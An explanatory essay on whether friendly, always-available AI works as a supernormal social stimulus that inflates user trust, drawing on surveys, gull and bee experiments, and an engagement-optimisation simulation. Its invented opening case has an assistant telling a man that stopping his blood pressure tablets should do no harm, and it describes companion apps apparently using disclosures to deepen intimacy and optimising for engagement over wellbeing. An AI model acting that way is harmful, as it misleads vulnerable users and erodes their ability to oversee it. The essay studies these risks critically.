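# Supernormal social stimuli from AI and the limits of user-trust calibration

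## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus that normally triggers it. The term comes from ethology, the study of animal behaviour. In the best-known case, gull chicks pecked more at a painted stick than at a lifelike model of a parent's head. Researchers now ask whether conversational AI that is friendly, patient and available at any hour can similarly draw more liking, trust or agreement than a human does. The concern is trust calibration, which is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its reliability. If a friendly manner raises trust without raising reliability, people will believe the system too readily, and they may be poor judges of when they are doing so.

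Suppose a man in his sixties lives alone and has talked to the same voice assistant most evenings for a year. It uses his name, picks up last week's conversation where he left it, and answers at any hour in the same unhurried voice. One night he mentions that his new blood pressure tablets make him dizzy, and asks whether he can stop taking them until he sees his doctor in a fortnight. The assistant says it is sorry he has had such a rotten week, and then that a short break should do no harm. He has to decide how far to believe it based on its voice, a year of kindness and the answer itself, but he can't tell from these how often the system is right about blood pressure drugs. He could ask a pharmacist in the morning, but whether he does depends on how much he already trusts the answer.

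The man is invented, but his habits are common. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) draws on a survey that Elon University ran in May. In that survey, 27% of US adults who use the internet counted as users of AI for social or emotional purposes, a broad category that includes anyone who had chatted with a language model for amusement in the past six months. Of these users, 67% had asked AI about health, fitness or lifestyle, 41% about a major financial decision and 30% about a legal matter. 46% had complete trust or a lot of trust in the information and advice they got.

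Estimates of how many people use AI this way depend heavily on how the question is worded. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had gone to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months, with 8% doing so every week and 4% every day. Most (68%) had turned to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and only 5% to AI made specifically for companionship, so the subject extends well beyond companion apps.

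Estimates are lower when the survey question is narrower. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that one US adult in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) puts the figure for companionship at 4%. In *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, Dolan (2026) reported that 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England used chatbots for mental health support, and that nearly all of those who did also had help from friends, family or professionals.

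At the other end, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports the much-quoted finding in its title, which covers Americans aged 13 to 17. The question described companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) adds that ChatGPT and Claude counted if teenagers used them that way. Robb, one of the two researchers behind the survey, told Education Week (2025) that some respondents may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots, which would inflate the figure. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which used a more specific question, reports that 37% of American 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.

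### The five premises

The argument runs from the man's conversation to a claim about who can keep AI systems in check. It has five premises.

1. People respond to social cues without first checking what produced them. A social cue is a perceptible sign, such as a tone of voice, a face or a kind word, that people read as coming from another mind. Researchers in human-computer interaction know a version of this idea as "computers are social actors". Nobody has to mistake the machine for a person for the premise to hold. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, interviewed heavy users of ChatGPT and of the companion app Replika, and describe people who formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities. On this premise the response comes first, and the denial does not cancel it.

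2. AI can supply these cues in strengths or combinations no person can sustain. Strength might mean more praise than any friend would give. Combination is the subtler idea. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that AI companions arguably exceed human partners in some respects, because they are always available and reliably validate a person's feelings without seeming to judge. A good friend can match the assistant's patience for an evening. Very few could do it at three in the morning, every night, for a year.

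3. The response to AI therefore exceeds the response to people. The "therefore" carries an assumption, namely that the response goes on growing as the cue grows. It might level off, or turn into distaste, as people's response to flattery often does once the flattery gets thick.

4. The stronger response includes trust that the system's reliability does not warrant. The name for this is overtrust, and showing it takes two measurements, one of how far people trust the system and one of how often it is right. High trust alone proves nothing. If the assistant were right about medicines nearly every time, the man would be making no great mistake in believing it.

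5. Users cannot correct this themselves, because the response has already affected the judgement they would use. One figure from the Imagining the Digital Future Center gives an idea of the difficulty: 20% of the social and emotional users had asked AI to help them assess whether their own use of AI was healthy or dependent. The premise allows that users notice things. In the same survey 35% thought the bot agreed with them too much at times, and Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 22% of American language model users had felt manipulated. What the premise denies is that people who notice go on to discount the system's advice by about the right amount.

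The conclusion is that oversight fails when it depends on such users. It leaves open other kinds of oversight, such as an auditor who reads transcripts but has never chatted with the system, or a program that flags dangerous medical advice. But in many private conversations the user is the only person present. The Click2Houston news report *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) covers a study in which 63% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told no one about it, so only they were in a position to catch bad advice.

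### Warmth, trust, reliance, attachment and oversight

Warmth is a friendly, caring and validating manner, as distinct from competence. The assistant is warm when it says it is sorry about the man's week, and it would be just as warm if its advice on the tablets were wrong. A system can also be warm without being what Kirk and colleagues call relationship-seeking, which means claiming feelings or experiences of its own, disclosing things about itself and signalling that it is invested in the user.

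Trust is the attitude that a system will serve one's goals. The man trusts the assistant if he expects its answer about the tablets to be sound. People can trust a system in one respect and doubt it in another, so asking only whether someone "trusts AI" doesn't establish in which respects they trust it. Among the Elon respondents, 46% had at least a lot of trust in what AI told them, but only 31% had that much trust in the privacy of their conversations.

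Reliance is acting on the system's answer. The man relies on it when he leaves the tablets in the cupboard. He might do so with little trust, because it is late and he has nobody else to ask, or he might trust the answer and still ring the pharmacist out of habit. Reliance without checking is easy to find. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), the network's founder, Tammy Haddad, summed up its poll by saying that more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an unchecked AI answer in the past week. Acting on an unchecked answer is not always overtrust, because many AI answers are right and checking takes time.

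Attachment is a bond with four markers, which De Freitas takes from the psychology of infants and their carers. Proximity maintenance is the wish to stay near. Separation distress is the sadness or longing that follows a loss, as when an outage takes the assistant offline for a weekend and the man is low and restless until it returns. A safe haven is someone to go to when upset, and a secure base is the felt security that lets a person go off and do things alone. When asked how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of the Elon group said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all, so social use and attachment are clearly different.

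Researchers do not always distinguish these terms in the same way. Kirk and colleagues treat reliance as one marker of attachment, and their idea of reliance includes both acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. For the five premises, it helps to keep reliance and attachment separate. Drivers rely on satellite navigation every day without feeling any bond with it, and a person could be very fond of a chatbot but never take its advice on medicines.

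Oversight means checking an AI system's conduct while having the power to correct, restrict or stop it. A nurse oversees an automated advice line if they review its answers and can take it out of service when it gets a dose wrong. The man has a little of this power too, since he can report a bad answer or stop using the service, but he can use that power only if he recognises the answer as bad.

### More persuasive, more likeable, more trusted

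People often say that AI "works better on us" than other people do, and the phrase covers at least three claims. AI is more persuasive if people's opinions or choices change more after a conversation with it than after one with a person. Testing this means comparing what people think or do with and without the conversation. AI is more likeable if people enjoy its company more or rate it higher, and more trusted if they have a stronger expectation that it will be right and will serve their interests.

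These often occur separately among people. A dull leaflet full of figures may change a vote without anyone liking it. Plenty of people adore an uncle whose investment tips they ignore, and a brusque surgeon can have a long waiting list. The same could be true of the assistant. If it convinced the man by listing six plausible reasons for a break from the tablets, and would have convinced him just as well in a flat voice, then its warmth did not cause the error and a colder assistant would not have protected him. So an experiment in which AI changes more minds than human debaters do is not evidence that people like it more, and high ratings for friendliness are weak evidence that anyone would rely on its advice about their health.

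Each claim also needs to specify which people the AI is compared with, because an AI can outdo a stranger more easily than a close relative. The choice can change the answer considerably. Among the Elon respondents, 39% agreed that AI understands them better than most people, but 59% would rather have a conversation with friends or family than with AI, and 11% would choose the AI.

### How the premises can fail separately

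The premises make different claims, so evidence against one may not refute the others, and the remedy depends on which one fails. If the first is false, and people do check where a cue comes from before they respond to it, then telling users plainly that they are talking to a machine should solve most of the problem. If the second holds for availability but not for kindness, the concern is limited to times when friends are unavailable. If only the fourth fails, people would be fonder of AI than of one another but still believe it only as much as it deserved, which might harm friendship but would not threaten oversight.

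The third premise contains the supernormal claim, but the conclusion can survive without it. People could still trust AI too much if they responded to it only as strongly as they do to a likeable person, since confidence tricksters succeed with ordinary human charm. Evidence that people prefer their friends to chatbots would therefore refute the comparison with the gull chicks without showing that the man with the tablets is safe. If the third premise were true, the problem would be larger, because people would have had little practice in resisting a pull stronger than any human one.

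Much of the argument's practical importance depends on the fifth. Overtrust that users can correct is a familiar problem, like a new driver's overconfidence, and experience may cure it. To correct it, users need ground-truth feedback, which means learning from an independent source whether the advice was right. The man would get some if he measured his blood pressure every morning. For many questions people now bring to AI, such as whether to leave a marriage or change careers, that feedback comes years late or never.

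## Supernormal stimuli in animals

The third premise, that people respond more strongly to AI than to one another, is modeled on the behavior of herring gull chicks. An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot on the lower half. A newly hatched chick pecks at the spot, and the parent brings up half-digested food for it. The chick will also peck at painted cardboard, so an experimenter can find out what triggers the pecking by changing one feature of the cardboard at a time and counting the pecks.

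In *On the Stimulus Situation Releasing the Begging Response* (1950), the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague A. C. Perdeck showed gull chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered. Some alterations, such as a long, narrow bill, raised the rate of pecking. But the chicks pecked most at a thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed end, though it hardly looked like a gull.

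Tinbergen found much the same with eggs. When he put dummy eggs beside the real ones of nesting birds, an oystercatcher would ignore its own egg and try to sit on a dummy far too big for it to cover. Ross-Smith's (2009) doctoral thesis, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, also lists supernormal responses to particular egg sizes and colours in herring gulls, greylag geese and pied flycatchers. It cites evidence that gull chicks from larger eggs are bigger and in better condition, so a preference for larger eggs would normally serve a parent well, but a large dummy egg contains no chick.

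### How well the gull experiments have held up

Tinbergen's work on gulls became a textbook classic, but part of it was less solid than the textbooks suggested. The usual account of his separate 1947 experiment on the colour of the beak spot is that chicks preferred red to any other colour. Carel ten Cate criticised the study in an essay, *Niko Tinbergen and the red patch on the herring gull's beak*, which the science blog Acronym Required (2009) describes. In the data that Tinbergen first published, the chicks pecked more at a head with a black spot. He later decided that he had mistakenly shown the red-spotted head more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures without repeating the experiment. A *Nature* news report, quoted in the blog post *Taking science on faith* (2009), compared the finding to an anecdote that became more legendary with each retelling.

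ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, made replicas of the old models and ran the experiment both ways. When they showed the red-spotted head more often than the rest, it again failed to come first, because the chicks lost interest in it faster. When they showed every head equally often, red came first and the ranking of the other colours stayed the same. Tinbergen had been right about the result of an experiment he never did. The episode also shows how easily a ranking can flip if subjects have met one stimulus more often than another.

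Tinbergen and Perdeck had not tested the rod's advantage statistically, so Ross-Smith checked it with lesser black-backed gulls, a related species, on the island of Flat Holm in the Bristol Channel. The 31 chicks had hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent. Ross-Smith showed each chick three objects for 30 seconds each, rolling a die to choose the order: a flat card head in profile, a card head as it would look from below, and a red rod 3 mm thick with three white stripes. The rod drew an average of 21.7 pecks, the profile 17.1 and the view from below 16.2.

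So chicks pecked about 27% more at the rod than at the ordinary head, a clear effect but smaller than one might expect from such a famous experiment. Card seems to be a fair substitute for a real head. In another of Ross-Smith's trials, 20 chicks pecked about as often at card heads (17.3 times) as at the heads of real gulls found dead in the colony (17.1 times). But a dead gull doesn't call or bring food, so we can't infer from these figures how the rod would compare with a live parent.

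Results from other species are mixed. Hailman (1962), in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, gave nine laughing gull chicks a card head with a very long, thin bill. It drew 20.7 pecks a minute, compared with 26.8 for a normal bill. The difference was not statistically significant, and there was no sign of a supernormal response. By contrast, Quine and Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, found that chicks pecked more at a red bill with a black tip, which adults have in winter, than at the plain red bill that adults have in the breeding season.

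### What experience changed

The pecking is instinctive, but experience altered it quickly. In Ross-Smith's trial with the rod and the two card heads, chicks pecked less at the third object they saw than at the first, although they saw each object only once. Chicks taken from nests, which had already spent time with their parents, had also begun to discriminate. The heavier ones, which were probably older, pecked more at real heads and less at flat card than the lighter ones did.

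The other objects in an experiment mattered even more. Ross-Smith used the same plain card head in two experiments with incubator-hatched chicks, both about a day old on average. It drew 10.4 pecks in the first experiment, where the chicks also saw heads with one feature of the rod each, and 20.1 in the second, where they also saw heads with three each. Ross-Smith suggests that the second set excited the chicks so much that they pecked harder at everything. The rod drew 22.0 pecks in the second experiment, not reliably more than the plain head, so its advantage had almost disappeared. Whether a stimulus counts as supernormal can therefore depend on what else the animal has just seen.

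The response to the rod itself was much harder to change and stayed high whatever other models the chicks had met. Heavier chicks from the nests pecked at it as much as lighter ones did, so time with real parents had not weakened the response. In the incubator-hatched chicks, it even grew over the first two days of life, faster than the response to the card head did. But no chick spent more than a few minutes with the rod, which is hardly long enough to learn that it never brings food.

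### Why exaggeration works

Part of the explanation is that chicks respond to separate features rather than to the head as a whole. Ross-Smith tested 22 chicks, adding the rod's features to the plain card head one at a time.

| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds | Gain over plain head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain head | 10.4 | – |
| Bill as thin as the rod | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Bill twice as long | 11.0 | 0.6 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 3.5 |
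| Three white stripes | 17.1 | 6.7 |
| The rod, with all four features | 20.9 | 10.5 |

The four separate gains add up to about 10.9, close to the rod's 10.5. Ethologists call this adding together of responses to different kinds of features heterogeneous summation. It explains how an object with no head can draw a stronger response than a head, as long as it has enough of the right features. It may also explain Hailman's result, because he changed only the bill's length and thickness, the two features that made almost no difference to Ross-Smith's chicks.

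Adding features increased pecking only up to a point. Ross-Smith also built heads with three of the four features, and the one that lacked only thinness drew 22.3 pecks, as many as the rod. The chicks seem to have been pecking about as fast as they could once a model had enough of the features.

Summation does not explain why a chick responds to white stripes at all, since no large white-headed gull has them on its bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled the parent's bill as a crouching chick first sees it, from below, where it looks long and narrow. Ross-Smith tested that idea with a view-from-below model, which did no better than the ordinary profile. Tinbergen and Perdeck's account also implies that the response should fade after the first feed, but it strengthens.

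Ross-Smith favours an explanation based on a feeding bias. Adult gulls of many species switch to worms and small fish when their chicks are very young, and on Flat Holm the food they regurgitated often contained reddish, segmented ragworms. Chicks there preferred striped food to plain food, even when the food was pasta and the stripes were only ridges. The thesis also cites an older observation that ring-billed gull chicks peeped at model heads but were nearly silent while pecking at rods, as if they took the rods for food. Similarly, female fish of several species prefer red mates, even where the males are not naturally red, probably because red signals nutritious food.

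Alternatively, the preference may have no function. A nervous system that evolved to handle a limited range of sights may happen to respond strongly to something outside that range, and the response stays hidden until the animal meets it. This is the by-product version of what biologists call sensory bias. Female least auklets, for example, prefer males with a crest, although males of their species do not grow one. Ross-Smith's experiments could not rule this out for gulls, and the thesis leaves the mechanism undecided.

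Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, offered a more general explanation, asymmetrical selection. If undersized eggs rarely hatch, a bird that prefers them will leave few young, so selection acts against that preference. But if eggs much larger than normal never appear in the nest, a preference for them doesn't affect how many young a bird leaves, and selection doesn't act against it. The preferred size can then end up larger than any real egg, which does no harm until an experimenter introduces a dummy. According to *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, a study of fish that live in empty snail shells, this requires that the benefit of preferring slight exaggeration outweigh the harm of sometimes choosing something too exaggerated.

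These explanations are compatible, because summation describes how a chick combines the features in front of it, while the other accounts concern how it came to respond to those features.

### Peak shift, worked through

An animal can also learn this kind of bias in a few hours. Psychologists train it to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one, such as two shades of the same colour. When they then offer a range of shades, it responds most strongly to a shade beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Derenne and colleagues list Staddon among those who used this effect, called peak shift, to explain supernormal stimuli, and Ross-Smith notes that some researchers regard the two as essentially the same.

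In the standard explanation, training with a reward builds up a tendency to respond, called excitation, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and spreads to similar ones. Training without a reward builds up a tendency to hold back, called inhibition, around the unrewarded stimulus. The animal's response to any stimulus is excitation minus inhibition.

Put the rewarded stimulus at 0 on a scale and the unrewarded one at −1. Let excitation be exp(−x²/2), a bell curve with a height of 1 at x = 0, and let inhibition be 0.5·exp(−(x+1)²/2), a bell curve half as high and centred on −1. The net response is then

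exp(−x²/2) − 0.5·exp(−(x+1)²/2).

| Position x | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The peak lies to the right of 0 because the excitation curve is flat at its top, so a small step to the right barely lowers excitation but lowers inhibition more. Between 0 and 0.29, excitation drops by 0.04 and inhibition by about 0.09, so the net response rises. Setting the slope of the net curve to zero gives x = 0.5(x+1)·exp(−x−0.5), whose solution is close to 0.29.

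Past the peak at 0.29, excitation falls faster than inhibition. The response is back to its level at the rewarded stimulus by 0.6, and is less than a fifth of that level by 2. Raising the strength of inhibition from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the peak out to about 0.45, but the response still eventually falls because excitation runs out. At the original peak, the animal responds only about 6% more strongly than it does to the rewarded stimulus.

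Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, measured peak shift in bumblebees. They trained the bees on artificial flowers, with sugar water in one colour and plain water in another. They then gave each bee 24 flowers in six colours, none with any sugar, and counted its first 20 choices. The bees chose the colour next to the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one, about as often as the rewarded colour itself. Strang and Muth call this a relatively weak peak shift. In a second experiment, they trained bees on the rewarded colour alone so that no inhibition would build up, and the peak shift disappeared.

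### Directional, but not open-ended

Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, describe the preference that peak shift produces as "directional, but limited". Ross-Smith's results show the same kind of limit in an instinctive response, pecking, in tests of 54 chicks with rods of seven thicknesses. The thinnest rod, at 1 mm, drew 13.3 pecks in 30 seconds. The rate rose to 18.6 at both 3 mm and 4.5 mm, then fell to 16.1 at 10 mm and 15.7 at 12 mm. Preferences for stripe width followed a similar pattern. Most chicks preferred 2 mm stripes to 1 mm ones, but when choosing between rods with three stripes, most preferred 3 mm stripes to 6 mm ones.

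A preference can look open-ended because the experiment didn't test extreme enough stimuli. In the study of shell-dwelling fish, the most common pattern was a preference for the most exaggerated shells tested, but those were only three standard deviations above the average and still within the range of plausible natural shells. The study suggests testing more exaggerated shells in future work. Claims that more of a cue always produces more of a response, including claims about a chatbot's warmth, need data from beyond the point where the response might start to weaken.

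Sometimes the exaggerated signal fails altogether. Common cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, where the chick ends up alone with foster parents much smaller than itself. Its begging calls are a standard example of a supernormal stimulus, because a single cuckoo chick can stimulate a pair of reed warblers as much as a whole brood of their own. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, tested whether the calls also work on barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. They fixed a small speaker within 30 cm of each nest at sites in north-eastern China and filmed the parents for an hour at a time. The speaker was silent at first, then played the calls of swallow chicks and of cuckoo chicks raised by reed warblers, in random order. In the final year of the study, they added the calls of one cuckoo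 raised by swallows.

They expected the cuckoo calls to increase feeding, but males made fewer feeding visits during both kinds of cuckoo call than during silence or swallow calls. Females made fewer visits only when they heard the cuckoos from reed warbler nests. The experiment has some weaknesses. The cuckoo recordings were slightly quieter, at about 62 and 59 decibels against 66 for the swallow chicks, and all the calls of swallow-raised cuckoos came from a single bird, recorded on a phone. Females also made no more visits during swallow calls than during silence, so the method may not be very good at detecting an increase. Still, a universal supernormal signal should increase feeding, and the experiment found only decreases or no change. A call that works on reed warblers may not work on swallows, so any claim that a stimulus is supernormal has to specify which animals it applies to.

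### Four conditions for a supernormal stimulus

People now use the word "supernormal" for many other things, such as junk food, and often mean only that something is hard to resist. The animal experiments support a stricter definition with four conditions.

1. There is a natural stimulus to compare it with. For the rod this is the parent's head, and Ross-Smith checked that card was a reasonable substitute. Without a comparison, a strong response is just a strong response.

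2. Someone has measured the same response to both, under the same conditions. Tinbergen's colour experiment went wrong here, because his chicks saw one head more often than the others.

3. The response to the artificial stimulus is stronger. The rod met this condition when chicks saw it beside two ordinary heads, but not when they saw it among heads that shared most of its features. Cuckoo calls did not meet it with barn swallows.

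4. The cue has come apart from the benefit that it normally signals. The rod brings no food, and the dummy egg will never hatch. If a chick pecked harder at a parent that brought twice as much food, it would be responding to a better parent, and there would be nothing supernormal about it. Checking this condition means measuring what the animal gets from its response as well as how strongly it responds.

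## Does the idea apply to people and to AI?

Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, applied Tinbergen's idea to people in *Supernormal Stimuli*, a 2010 book for general readers. Her argument rests on the fact that animals seldom encounter a supernormal stimulus unless an experimenter builds one, while people build their own. She argues that human instincts for food, sex and territory suit the savannah, and that people now make things that trigger those instincts more strongly than anything did there. Her examples include sugary drinks, French fries, stuffed animals with huge eyes, and diatribes about menacing enemies.

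Some of these examples fit the four conditions better than others. A sugary drink has the sweetness of ripe fruit, its natural counterpart, without most of the nourishment. But people may drink too much of it because of how the body regulates appetite, rather than because they prefer it to fruit, in which case it would fail the third condition. Barrett also lists atomic bombs, which don't clearly exaggerate any natural stimulus.

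In a later encyclopedia entry, also called *Supernormal Stimuli*, Barrett (2016) defines the term as any stimulus that triggers an instinctual reaction more strongly than the stimulus the instinct evolved for. This definition leaves out the fourth condition, so it would include a food that was both tastier and healthier than anything on the savannah. Hendlin (2018), in *I Am a Fake Loop*, comes closer to the stricter definition by applying Barrett's account to advertising. On this view, advertising excites an instinct and then sells people a product that fails to satisfy it.

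### From junk food to chatbots

In two essays from 2025, the education scholar Punya Mishra extends the idea to AI. The first describes chatbots as perhaps the most sophisticated supernormal stimulus yet, because they amplify the most appealing parts of human company (unconditional regard, endless patience, perfect attention) and leave out the friction. Chatbots can also change their manner to suit each user, whereas every chick in Tinbergen's experiments saw the same rod with white bands. *Irresistible by Design*, the second essay, adds that the companion app Character.AI appears to use what people disclose about themselves to heighten intimacy and keep them talking.

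Barrett and Mishra disagree about how much recognising a supernormal stimulus helps people resist it. Barrett thinks recognition is the first step to overriding the stimulus, because the large human brain gives people a self-control that Tinbergen's birds lacked. Mishra is less hopeful, and cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who said that decades of studying errors of judgement had taught him to recognise them but not to avoid them. Their dispute concerns the fifth premise, and neither writer settles it. Mishra's essays rely on analogy and reported cases, including a teenager's suicide, and include no experiment that measures the same response to a chatbot and to a person.

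### What AI companions combine

De Freitas claims more specifically that AI companions are "hyper attachment objects" because of the features they combine. The working paper compares them with four other things people become attached to. In the table below, "yes" marks a feature that De Freitas considers at least partly characteristic of the group.

| | Reciprocal | Available | Validating | Non-judgmental |
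|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | – | yes | – | – |
| Celebrities | – | – | – | – |
| Pets | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Other people | yes | – | yes | – |
| AI companions | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A reciprocal target can respond to what the person does, and an available one is there reliably and on demand. A validating target tends to affirm the person's feelings or point of view, and a non-judgmental one is unlikely to criticise or reject them. A dog comes close to having all four properties, but it can't tell its owner that she was right to be angry with her sister. A friend can, but isn't always available and may take the sister's side. De Freitas adds that AI companions also seem to understand feelings and have an inner life, and can appeal for care.

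De Freitas offers these as comparisons between typical cases, and many people are more patient than the table suggests. A bigger problem is that we can't tell how strong an attachment will be by counting features. In a survey De Freitas cites, Replika users expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet, which has fewer of the features.

The result also depends on which features the table includes. One man Manoli and colleagues interviewed describes himself as married to his Replika and takes it for walks in the park on his phone, but he says it isn't the same as holding hands with someone. If the table included physical presence, it would show that AI companions lack a feature that pets and people have.

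AI companions offer some things that no human can. One ChatGPT user told Manoli and colleagues that no human could tolerate someone asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day. Another woman was heartbroken when her Replika said it wanted a holiday of a week or two. She pleaded for forgiveness, then erased the conversation from its memory, which she could not have done with a husband.

A single system can also keep up a very large number of relationships at once. De Freitas puts the companion chatbot XiaoIce at more than 660 million users and Character.AI at 28 million active ones. A fault in such a system could therefore reach many people. The scale isn't itself a cue, because users don't see the other conversations, but they do notice that the companion is never busy with someone else.

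A relationship with an AI companion also doesn't have to end. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists this lack of a natural endpoint among the traits that might cause harm, though it presents its causal claims as hypotheses to be tested. It quotes a Replika user who had begun to worry about what would become of his companion if he could no longer talk to it. Designing companions to die might not help, since children were distressed when their Tamagotchis, digital pets from the 1990s, died of neglect. Some Tamagotchis instead grew up, found a partner and left, which Knox and colleagues think could be a gentler model. A company can also end the relationship at any time by withdrawing the product. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that it temporarily brought the model back.

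### A model of preferring what helps less

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) uses a small computer simulation to show how a cue could occur without its benefit, as the fourth condition requires. A simulated agent moves around a grid and has five needs, taken from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: bodily needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation. Each need has a satisfaction level that falls by a fixed amount at every step. The agent always attends to the lowest unmet need in the hierarchy, and it stays at a cell that meets that need until the need is fully satisfied or a lower one becomes pressing.

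Each of these cells has a salience, which is how attractive it is to the agent, and a replenishment rate, which is how quickly it satisfies the need. The agent remembers the cells it has found and goes back to the most salient one. This works well in what Lehman calls the supportive environment, where more salient cells also replenish the need faster. In the adversarial environment, Lehman adds belonging cells that are more salient than the ordinary ones but replenish the need more slowly.

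The slower cells do so much damage because they give the agent little more than it loses. Suppose the agent needs 20 points of belonging and loses 1 point at every step. An ordinary cell gives 5 points a step, a net gain of 4, so the agent leaves after 5 steps. A cell that gives a quarter as much adds 1.25 points a step, a net gain of only 0.25, so the agent would need 80 steps. It may have to leave to find food well before then, and it never starts on esteem. In Lehman's simulations, agents in the adversarial environment spent more time engaged and had fewer needs met on average. The slower the added cells were, the worse the agents did.

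Lehman then started from the supportive environment and let an optimisation program adjust the salience, replenishment rate and number of the belonging cells. When the program optimised for the agent's flourishing, measured by the number of needs met, it produced cells that both attracted the agent and met its need, and engagement rose as a by-product. When it optimised for engagement, both measures rose at first, but flourishing then fell as the program filled the grid with attractive cells that barely met the need. A company optimising for engagement could therefore see both measures improve for months and conclude that more engagement was good for its users. Knox and colleagues note that XiaoIce's developers have explicitly optimised it for engagement.

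The result follows from what Lehman built into the model, and Lehman presents it as an illustration. The agent's rule for choosing cells never changes, so it can't learn that an attractive cell leaves it lonely, whereas a person who felt no better after a month of evening chats might try something else. The simulation also assumes that some sources of belonging are attractive but poor. It can't show whether AI companions are among them, which would take evidence from people.

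### Instinct and culture

A more basic objection to extending the idea to people is that early ethologists explained supernormal stimuli with a theory of instinct that their field has since mostly discarded. In that theory, an animal has an innate releasing mechanism, an inborn filter tuned to a simple feature called a sign stimulus. When the feature appears, the filter releases a fixed action pattern, a stereotyped piece of behaviour such as pecking. A writer who says that chatbots "trigger our social instincts" is therefore relying on a mechanism that specialists no longer accept, even for many animals.

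This is a stronger objection to Barrett's definition, which requires an instinct, than to the four conditions, which don't. Peak shift, for instance, is learned, and people could similarly acquire a bias towards exaggerated kindness by learning over many years which faces and voices come before help. But that bias would vary with upbringing, so we would have no reason to expect every user to respond alike.

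Culture changes how such a bias works. People learn from one another what to want and what to be wary of, and they can pass on warnings about temptations they have never faced. Some of this is already happening with AI. In Manoli and colleagues' survey, heavy Replika users rated their shame about the chatbot at 7.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, and heavy ChatGPT users rated theirs at 5.6. One woman who felt that ChatGPT had made her lazy had started monitoring her young son's use of it.

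A culture can also accept an artificial pleasure without its members being fooled by it. Dubourg and Baumard (2022), in *Why and How Did Narrative Fictions Evolve?*, treat novels, films and games as entertainment technologies, and point out that people enjoy these stories while knowing they are false. Conversations with AI don't yet have such settled conventions, and the same chatbot may play a character one evening and give advice on medicines the next. Culture can also make things worse, because companies can copy whatever keeps their competitors' users talking.

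### Computers as social actors

The first premise has a longer experimental history than the rest of the argument. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues took findings about how people treat one another and tested whether they held when a computer replaced one of the people. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed a series of these experiments and concluded that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly". For instance, people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, even while denying that a computer deserved such treatment.

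One of the experiments bears directly on trust. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, asked 56 students to rank 12 items, such as a torch and a bottle of salt tablets, by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert. Each student then discussed the items with a computer, whose ranking was a fixed scrambling of the student's, and ranked them again. Some students were told beforehand that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. They moved their rankings closer to the computer's and rated its information as friendlier and of higher quality, although the computer gave every student identical information. Telling students that they and the computer were on the "blue team" had no effect.

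So a belief about the relationship raised people's opinion of advice that had not improved, as the fourth premise requires. But sharing an evaluation is also a practical reason to cooperate, so we can't be sure that the students were responding to a purely social cue. The experiment also had no human teammates. Nass and colleagues compared their results with earlier research on human teams and found a similar response to computers, but they did not claim it was stronger.

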